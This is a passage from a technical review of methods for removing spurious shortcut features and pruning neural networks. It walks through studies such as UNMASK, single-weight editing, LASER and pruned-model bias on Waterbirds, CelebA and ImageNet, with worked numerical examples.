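For the smaller CLIP on Waterbirds, a simpler method that only averages descriptions over different backgrounds did better than DIAL, at 60.3%. Yalavarthi and colleagues suspect that "land background" covers too many different scenes for a short phrase to capture. A second version, DIAL+, searches for the shortcut without being given its name. It did about as well as DIAL in most tests but gained less than a point on this one.

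Subtracting directions removed shortcuts more effectively than setting the same autoencoder features to zero, probably because other, unidentified features carry part of the shortcut along the same directions. But core features may lie close to these directions, so subtraction can weaken them too. If the direction for a bird's shape has a cosine similarity of 0.6 to the direction for water, removing the water direction completely also shortens the shape signal to 0.8 of its length.

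*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) uses a language model to name possible shortcuts. Given training texts without labels, the model lists surface patterns that should not matter and writes each as a small program that returns true or false, such as a check for negation words. Statistical tests discard patterns that do not predict a label. A second language model then rewrites texts to remove each remaining pattern while keeping the meaning. A pattern counts as a shortcut only if its removal lowers the classifier's probability for the associated label.

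This last check ruled out some patterns that had passed the statistical tests. On MultiNLI, the sentence-pair task in which negation is a shortcut for contradiction, ten patterns passed those tests. The classifier BERT used nine of them, and the related RoBERTa used six. One of the strongest patterns in the data multiplied the odds of its label by ten, but neither model used it. On film reviews, the researchers could test 13 patterns, mostly words that express an opinion. The classifier did not depend on any of them when the rewritten text expressed the same opinion in other words.

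Even when the shortcut was known, deleting it was not the best remedy. For CivilComments, the rules labeled bias automatically, and retraining BERT's last layer with those labels raised worst-group accuracy from 59.0% to 71.8%. Erasing the directions that carried the patterns, without that retraining on balanced groups, reached 65.4%. On MultiNLI, erasing them lowered BERT's ordinary accuracy by about 15 points. Negation also changes what a sentence means, so a classifier that can't represent it loses information it needs for the task. Ravuru and Srivastava say their method cannot find shortcuts such as topic or style, which no simple rule can express.

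### Editing a single weight

Hakemi and colleagues change one weight per class and leave the rest of the network alone. Someone first has to name the unwanted feature. The method then works as follows:

1. Copy the network, and train a new last layer on the copy to recognise the unwanted feature, for example water or land.
2. Use activations and gradients in the copy to find the connection that matters most for that feature.
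3. Change the corresponding weight w in the original network to −(‖w‖² − w² + 1) / w, where ‖w‖² is the sum of the squares of all the weights that feed the class score.

The formula is meant to neutralise the feature by turning the plane that the score describes until it is at right angles to its old position. Take a score with two weights, y = 2x₁ + x₂. The sum of squares is 5, so the first weight becomes −(5 − 4 + 1) / 2 = −1. The direction perpendicular to the old plane is (2, 1, −1), where the last entry belongs to y, and the direction perpendicular to the new plane is (−1, 1, −1). Multiplying the two directions entry by entry and adding the results gives −2 + 1 + 1 = 0, so the planes are at right angles.

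But the first feature still affects the score. It used to raise it by 2 and now lowers it by 1. Hakemi and colleagues also define a partial edit with a rate r between 0 and 1:

new weight = r × (fully edited weight) + (1 − r) × (old weight)

In the example, this is 2 − 3r. An edit of r = 2/3 sets the weight to zero, which is ordinary pruning, and a larger edit reverses the feature.

In general, the weight reaches zero at r = w² / (‖w‖² + 1). This value is tiny for a last layer with thousands of inputs, because one squared weight is a small part of the sum. For a weight of 0.1 and a sum of squares of 2, pruning corresponds to r = 0.3%, and the full edit changes the weight to −29.9. The best rates in the experiments were about 13% for Waterbirds and 65% for CelebA, so the successful edits very probably reversed the weight's sign.

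A reversed weight can help if several units carry the shortcut. Suppose the bird classifier has a shape weight of 2 and three background units with a weight of 1 each, and we edit the first of these:

| Rate r | Edited weight | Total background weight | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 3 | Wrong when the scenery misleads |
| 1/8 | 0 | 2 | Tie when the scenery misleads |
| 3/8 | −2 | 0 | Always right |
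| 1 | −7 | −5 | Wrong when the scenery matches |

Pruning the unit is not enough, but reversing it cancels the other two. This works only while the three units keep rising and falling together. Hakemi and colleagues' tests on whole classes are consistent with this explanation. Editing one weight reduced accuracy on a CIFAR-10 class to almost zero, well below the 10% expected from guessing.

In MetaShift, the third dataset in the table, the training photos show cats with sofas or beds and dogs with benches or bikes, while the test photos show both animals with shelves. The gap is the difference between average and worst-group accuracy, in percentage points.

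| Dataset | Worst group before | Worst group after | Gap before | Gap after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 75.3% | 93.2% | 24.4 | 1.9 |
| CelebA | 48.8% | 84.9% | 47.1 | 5.4 |
| MetaShift | 62.1% | 78.3% | 10.8 | 0.1 |

On Waterbirds and MetaShift, no method in the researchers' comparison had higher worst-group accuracy than the edit. On CelebA, several methods that train or retrain the network did better, reaching 87% to 91%. The edit also used a lot of outside information. For Waterbirds, the researchers trained the copy on 16,788 pictures, using water and land scenes from a separate collection, Places365. For CelebA, they used gender labels for all 202,599 portraits in the collection, not only the training pictures. They chose r by tracking each group's accuracy and stopping when a different group became the worst. That requires bias labels on some evaluation data, although their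 comparison lists the method as using none. A hospital could make the edit without the original training data, but it would need its own pictures of the shortcut and a labelled test set.

The edit also needs a unit that is reasonably exclusive to the feature. In a network that sorts digits into even and odd, Hakemi and colleagues tried removing each digit in turn and succeeded with every digit except 3. They suspect that everything the network uses to detect a 3 also occurs in an 8.

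### How much of a shortcut to remove

Hakemi and colleagues made the edit adjustable because they regard spuriousness as a matter of degree. They draw on Eastwood, Singh and colleagues (2023), who argue in *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* that an unstable feature, whose relation to the label changes from place to place, can still improve predictions if the classifier uses it correctly in each place.

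Suppose the bird's shape is right 90% of the time, the two types of bird are equally common, and the errors of shape and background are independent. The best prediction then adds up the log-odds of the two features. If the shape keeps its weight of 2, the best weight for the background is:

| Background matches the bird | Best background weight |
|---|---|
| 95% of the time | 2.7 |
| 80% | 1.3 |
| 50% | 0 |
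| 10% | −2.0 |

Complete removal is best only where the scenery is unrelated to the bird. At 80%, partial removal is better. A scenery weight of 1.3 is too small to change the prediction when the bird's shape is clear, but it can decide the prediction when the bird is too blurred to recognise. Which row applies depends on where people use the classifier. Partial removal also has to be the last step, because the benefit disappeared when Zheng and colleagues scaled units down to a fifth and then retrained the last layer.

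Eastwood and colleagues show how to find the right weight from unlabelled pictures taken in the new place. They assume that the stable feature predicts the label equally well everywhere, and that the stable and unstable features are independent once the label is known. The stable feature then supplies provisional labels, and a correction removes the effect of their errors:

true probability = (provisional probability + ε₀ − 1) / (ε₀ + ε₁ − 1)

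where ε₀ and ε₁ are the accuracies of the provisional labels for the two classes.

For example, suppose the shape is right 75% of the time. The method draws each provisional label at random with the probability that the shape gives it, so a label is correct with probability 0.75² + 0.25² = 62.5%. If only 10% of the birds on water in the new region are waterbirds, 40% of them will be provisionally labeled as waterbirds. The formula recovers the true share, (0.40 + 0.625 − 1) / 0.25 = 10%, so the classifier now treats water as evidence against a waterbird in this region.

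In a simulation with these percentages, ordinary training gave an accuracy of 9.9% in the new environment because the classifier relied on the unstable feature. Using only the stable feature gave 74.9%, and adapting the use of the unstable one gave 89.2%, close to the best possible 90%. The gains were smaller on PACS, which shows the same kinds of object in photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches. Adaptation added 2.1 to 2.9 points there.

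The method needs a classifier that relies only on stable features and gives accurate probabilities, which Eastwood and colleagues consider the hardest part to obtain. They trained theirs on data from several known environments. The method also needs the unstable feature to remain available, so someone who has permanently pruned the background units can no longer adapt them to a new region.

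## What does general-purpose pruning do to accuracy and generalisation?

Engineers usually prune without targeting a specific feature and judge the result by average accuracy on data similar to the training data. Pruning can also change accuracy on rare groups, such as waterbirds on land, and under changed conditions, such as blurred photographs or a new region.

Average accuracy shows little about either, because a large loss in a small group barely changes it and a slight gain in the other groups can outweigh that loss.

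### Images that pruned classifiers forget

Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019), in *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, trained 30 ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet at each of several levels of magnitude pruning. They counted how many of the 1,000 classes changed significantly in accuracy relative to the average. They also counted how many of the 50,000 test images had a different most common answer from the pruned networks than from the unpruned ones.

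| Weights removed | Average accuracy | Classes affected | Images with a changed answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7% | – | – |
| 30% | 76.5% | 68 | 1,819 |
| 50% | 75.9% | 170 | 2,193 |
| 70% | 75.0% | 372 | 3,073 |
| 90% | 72.6% | 637 | 5,136 |

The smaller counts are close to what would appear without any pruning. Testing 1,000 classes at the 5% significance level gives about 50 positive results by chance. Storing the weights with 16-bit precision, without pruning, left accuracy at 76.7%, yet 58 classes and 2,019 images still counted as affected. Pruning 30% of the weights therefore had little effect beyond the usual variation between training runs, but the effect of pruning 70% or 90% is clear. On average, the classes that lost accuracy lost far more than the others gained.

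The images that pruned networks classified differently were already difficult for an unpruned network, which classified 39.8% of them correctly, compared with 76.8% of all test images. Hooker and colleagues asked 85 people to examine a sample of 1,230 images. The label was wrong or impossible to confirm for 20.1% of the images with changed classifications and 8.9% of the others. Classification required telling similar classes apart, such as two kinds of crab, for 43.6% of the images with changed classifications and 8.9% of the others. Pruning therefore removed both bad labels and real detail that the networks had learned.

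Pruning reduced accuracy more on altered or difficult images than on ordinary ones. Removing 90% of the weights lowered accuracy by about 5% in relative terms on ordinary images, 7.7% on images with altered brightness, and 40.1% on images with shot noise, a grainy kind of interference. The pruned networks also lost more accuracy on ImageNet-A, a set of 7,500 unedited photographs that networks tend to misclassify, than on ordinary images.

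These networks lost their weights gradually during training, so the remaining weights had time to adjust. Pruning a finished network offline doesn't let the remaining weights adjust, so it would probably do more damage at the same level of pruning.

### Bias in pruned face classifiers

*Characterising Bias in Compressed Models* (2020) applies the same test to the blond-hair task on CelebA. Attributes that are rare in the training set were over-represented among the images that pruning affected most.

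In *Bias in Pruned Vision Models*, Iofinova, Peste and Alistarh (2023) found less harm at moderate levels of pruning. They trained a ResNet-18 to predict all 40 CelebA attributes at once and gradually removed the smallest weights during training. Average accuracy was 90.4% without pruning, 91.5% with 98% or 99% of the weights removed, and 91.1% with 99.5% removed.

Their main measure of bias compares the network's answers with the true labels. For an attribute that is more common among men, such as a big nose, it is

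bias amplification = share of men among those the network says have it − share of men among those who do

Bias amplification is 0.05 if men make up 70% of the people with big noses but 75% of the people the network labels as having big noses. Unpruned networks already had values up to about 0.05. Bias amplification rose slightly between 90% and 95% pruning and more steeply above 95%.

The researchers link this rise to uncertainty. The share of predictions with a probability between 0.1 and 0.9 was roughly twice as high in the network with 99.5% of its weights removed as in the unpruned one. The unpruned network predicted the rarer value of an attribute 90% as often as it occurred, and the pruned network 81% as often. After pruning, the predictions for different attributes were also easier to guess from one another. When a network's prediction of whether a nose is big is uncertain, it may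 depend more on other visible attributes, including the person's gender.

Bias amplification is a limited measure here. The pictures are cropped, so a necktie is often out of view and the network has to predict it from the rest of the person. A network can also have low bias amplification while doing badly on every group, so the measure is not a substitute for worst-group accuracy.

How the networks were trained mattered as much as pruning. Before any pruning, networks trained to predict only one attribute had about three times as much bias amplification for men as networks trained to predict several (0.15 instead of 0.04 for the oval-face attribute), and pruning hardly changed it. Iofinova and colleagues say their pruned networks were more accurate than those in earlier work because they trained them longer and ranked weights across the whole network instead of within each layer.

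The 2023 paper reports that resetting the decision threshold for each attribute, using ordinary labels from a validation set, nearly eliminated the bias at up to 90% pruning. However, *On the Utility and Effects of Efficiency in Artificial Neural Networks* (Iofinova, 2026), a doctoral thesis that extends this work, reports that the new thresholds lowered bias amplification by only about 0.01 on average, and that training five times as long had a similar or smaller effect. Supplying the correct answer for the most uncertain 5% of predictions cut the average bias of the most heavily pruned network by 23%, but this requires a person to label those pictures.

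### Planted shortcuts

Iofinova and colleagues also tested how pruning affects reliance on a known shortcut. They put a small yellow square on 95% of the training pictures of smiling faces and 5% of the others, or turned those pictures grey. In the test set, the cue was equally common in both classes. The networks relied heavily on the cue, and pruning did not reduce this reliance. For some attributes, including smiling, the bias grew slightly as pruning removed more weights.

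Similarly, in De Moura Matos and colleagues' comparison on coloured digits, deleting the smallest filters from an already trained network never raised its accuracy on unbiased images.

### Pruning as noise

Many researchers have found that pruning improves a network's accuracy on new images from the same source as its training images. The traditional explanation is that a smaller network has less room to memorise its training data, but this explanation fits poorly with the observation that larger networks usually generalise better.

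Bartoldson, Morcos and colleagues (2019), in *The Generalization-Stability Tradeoff In Neural Network Pruning*, propose that pruning helps by disturbing the network while it is still learning. They measured the disturbance as

instability = (accuracy just before pruning − accuracy just after) / accuracy just before

so a fall from 80% to 60% gives 0.25. They trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10 and deleted filters in several rounds, with training in between. The less stable the pruning, the higher the final accuracy tended to be. The correlation between stability and final accuracy was −0.73 for one type of network and −0.43 for another. Deleting the largest filters did more immediate harm than deleting the smallest but led to better networks in the end.

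Deleting the largest filters no longer had an advantage when the researchers removed 59% of a ResNet-18's parameters instead of 46%.

To test whether the benefit depended on making the network smaller, researchers set the same filters to zero for only 50 training batches instead of deleting them permanently, then let them learn again. Final accuracy was about the same. Adding random noise to the weights for long enough also helped. The benefit therefore seems to come from the other filters learning to work without the missing ones, as they do under dropout. Offline pruning disturbs the network in the same way but doesn't train it afterwards.

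### Retraining and wrong labels

Jin, Carbin and colleagues (2022), in *Pruning's Effect on Generalization Through the Lens of Training and Regularization*, separated the effect of deletion from the effect of extra training. The pruning method they studied has four steps:

1. Train the network fully.
2. Delete the 20% of the remaining weights that are closest to zero.
3. Reset the learning rate, which controls the size of the training steps, to an early value and train again.
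4. Repeat the second and third steps.

The control network went through the same training as the pruned network but kept all its weights. For a VGG-16 on CIFAR-10, the two networks were equally accurate as long as the pruned one kept more than 1% of its weights. On the other standard datasets, the control also matched or beat the best pruned network. The gain on clean data thus came from the additional training.

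Pruning did help when some labels were wrong. The researchers randomly mislabelled some of the training examples in 13 tests across several networks and datasets, and pruning beat the extra training alone in nine of them. For VGG-16, pruning raised accuracy over ordinary training by 5.2 points with 15% wrong labels, 16.1 points with 30% and 34.6 points with 60%. The pruned network still fitted most of the correct labels but had largely stopped fitting the wrong ones. Training a narrower network from the start had a similar effect, so the number of weights seems to matter more than which ones pruning removes.

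This is good evidence that pruning with retraining can remove fitted noise. But a rare exception can look like a wrong label. If a network relies on scenery to classify birds, the label on a photograph of a waterbird on land contradicts the evidence the network uses. A network with too little capacity to fit mislabelled pictures may also fail to fit that photograph. Sagawa and colleagues' network failed to fit such photographs when they strongly penalised large weights.

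### Removing frequencies from a network that adds

In a few cases, removal alone has improved a trained network. The clearest case is in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), in which Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained a small transformer to add two numbers modulo 113, which is like adding hours on a clock with 113 positions. The training data contained 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. The network first memorised these pairs and much later learned to add pairs it had not been trained on, a delayed change that researchers call grokking.

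The trained network turns each number into an angle and adds the angles. To add a and b, it scores each candidate answer c by

sum over key frequencies k of cos(2πk(a + b − c) / 113)

with a different strength for each frequency. Every cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when c is correct. This network used the frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five have equal strength, the right answer scores 5 and the number next to it scores about −2. A single cosine with k = 1 would give 1 and 0.998, which are hard to tell apart.

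Removing any one of the key frequencies from the output did significant damage. Keeping only the key frequencies lowered the loss by 70%, from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 0.7 × 10⁻⁷. The other components were therefore slightly harmful, and were probably remnants of memorisation. But the network was already almost always right, so the improvement made no practical difference.

For this removal, Nanda and colleagues needed the network's outputs for all 12,769 pairs, including those it had not trained on, but not the correct answers. In another version, which came closer to using the weights alone, they found ten directions in the output weights, a sine and a cosine for each key frequency, and removed everything else from the last hidden layer's activations. This halved the loss. To know to look for these directions, someone would already have to know that the network worked with frequencies.

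Removal might help more in a network that has not finished learning. The loss with only the key frequencies began to fall while the ordinary test loss was still high, so the general method was already forming alongside the memorised answers. Later in training, weight decay, which shrinks all weights a little at every step, cleared most of the memorised part without pruning. However, the researchers identified the key frequencies from the finished network.

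*Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) ranks frequencies by their strength in the first layer's weights, without using any data. Networks trained on addition modulo 31 depended on the highest-ranked frequencies.

Networks sometimes need their weak frequencies. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) repeats the removal for subtraction. Keeping only the key frequencies left the loss near zero for addition but raised it to about 0.7 for subtraction, because the network also relied on frequencies below the threshold for "key".

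### LASER

Sharma, Ash and Misra (2023), in *The Truth is in There*, improved language models by simplifying a single weight matrix. Their method, LASER (layer-selective rank reduction), uses the singular value decomposition, which writes a matrix as a sum of simple parts in order of strength. For example, the matrix with rows (3, 1) and (1, 3) is the sum of

- a part of strength 4, with rows (2, 2) and (2, 2)
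- a part of strength 2, with rows (1, −1) and (−1, 1).

Without the weaker part, the matrix still turns the input (1, 1) into (4, 4), but it turns (1, −1) into (0, 0) instead of (2, −2). LASER deletes the weaker parts of one chosen matrix and leaves the rest of the model unchanged.

The main test used GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, and CounterFact, a set of questions about facts such as a person's mother tongue. Simplifying one matrix raised accuracy from 13.3% to 24.1% without retraining. Among questions the model already answered correctly, the share it also answered correctly in every rewording rose by about 25 percentage points. The gains were mostly on facts that rarely appear in the training data, the opposite of the pattern in Hooker and colleagues' image classifiers.

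Sharma and colleagues found that the deleted parts, used by themselves, produced either a wrong answer of the right kind, such as another language when the correct answer was a language, or very common words such as "the" and "of". On the questions that LASER corrected, the original model had mostly answered with such common words. Some of the gain may therefore come from the model answering directly instead of starting a longer phrase.

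General ability declined only slightly, with perplexity on GPT-J's training data rising from 4.8 to between 4.9 and 5.0. But the benefit depended on which matrix was simplified. Simplifying the MLP matrices helped in the later layers but was harmful in the early ones.

The paper describes LASER as needing no additional data. This is true of the deletion itself, but choosing what to delete required questions with known answers, because the researchers tried many combinations of matrix, layer and strength and kept the one that helped most. Those questions count as new information under the four data levels unless they come from the training data.

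### Low-curvature directions and memorised text

*From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (2025) selects what to remove by the curvature of the loss, as Optimal Brain Damage does, but scores directions across many weights. A direction that many examples share should have a high average curvature, while one that serves a single memorised passage should have a low one. Suppose one direction has a curvature of 1 for each of 1,000 passages, and another has a curvature of 100 for one passage and 0 for the rest. Their averages are 1 and 0.1, so deletion by average curvature removes the second direction first.

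Removing low-curvature directions from language models strongly suppressed recitation of memorised text and left the models coherent. In image classifiers, it improved validation accuracy. The method estimates curvature with K-FAC, an approximation built from activations and gradients, so it needs a reference sample but not a list of the memorised passages.

The curvature method mainly reduced accuracy on arithmetic and on recalling facts without a source text. Accuracy on questions that come with a text to consult, and on logical reasoning without numbers, mostly held steady and sometimes improved. LASER had improved recall of facts, so deleting "weak" directions has no consistent effect on factual knowledge. LASER selected edits that improved this recall, whereas the curvature method had no such test.

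In a biased classifier, averaging would put the features needed for rare exceptions at risk, as it does with ablation effects. The method would tend to delete a direction that matters only for waterbirds on land and keep the background direction, which helps on nearly every picture.

### Language models pruned without retraining

LASER and the curvature method remove carefully chosen parts. Ordinary pruning of small language models usually just makes them worse. Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *How Pruning Reshapes Features*, pruned three models in a single pass, either by weight size or with Wanda. The table gives perplexity on Wikipedia text, where lower is better:

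| Model | Intact | Weight size, 30% removed | Wanda, 30% | Weight size, 50% | Wanda, 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 64.2 | 333 | 822 | over 1,000,000 | 34,020 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 410 | 2,359 | 489 | 303,290 | 904 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 17.7 | not reported | 20.9 | 2,583 | 53.1 |

No pruned model improved. Borobia and colleagues write that Wanda was consistently better than pruning by weight size, but it was worse for Gemma 3 when 20%, 30% or 40% of the weights were removed. They suspect that short test passages inflated the values for Gemma 2. Larger models can tolerate more pruning, since Llama-3-8B kept a perplexity below 10 after Wanda removed half its weights.

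To test which features survive pruning, the researchers then trained one sparse autoencoder on an intact model and another on its pruned version. They counted a feature as surviving if the two autoencoders had closely matching directions for it. After they removed the smallest 30% of Gemma 3's weights by magnitude, 76.0% of the rarest fifth of features survived, compared with 14.6% of the most frequent fifth. This suggests that pruning spares specialised features, contrary to the evidence from image classifiers.

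Another possible explanation is that rare features, which get few updates in training, match simply because neither autoencoder moved them far from a shared starting point. Two autoencoders trained on the same intact model from different random starting points shared fewer than 4% of their features, so matches of 50% to 80% between an intact and a pruned model probably depend on a shared starting point.

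Surviving features were no more important to the output than the others. Borobia and colleagues took the 100 features with the best matches and the 100 with the worst, ablated them one at a time, and measured how much the model's predictions shifted. In the intact Gemma 3, the average shift was 0.695 for the best matches and 0.696 for the worst. The difference was at most 1.2% in every model.

The test may have been too coarse to detect a difference between the two groups of features. Running a model through its autoencoder changes the predictions even with no feature ablated, because the autoencoders did not reproduce 36% to 41% of the variation in the intact models' activations. Only 64 of Gemma 3's 9,216 features are active at any one word, so ablating a typical feature should usually have no effect. Most of the shift of about 0.7 probably came from the autoencoder's own errors, which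 are the same for both groups.
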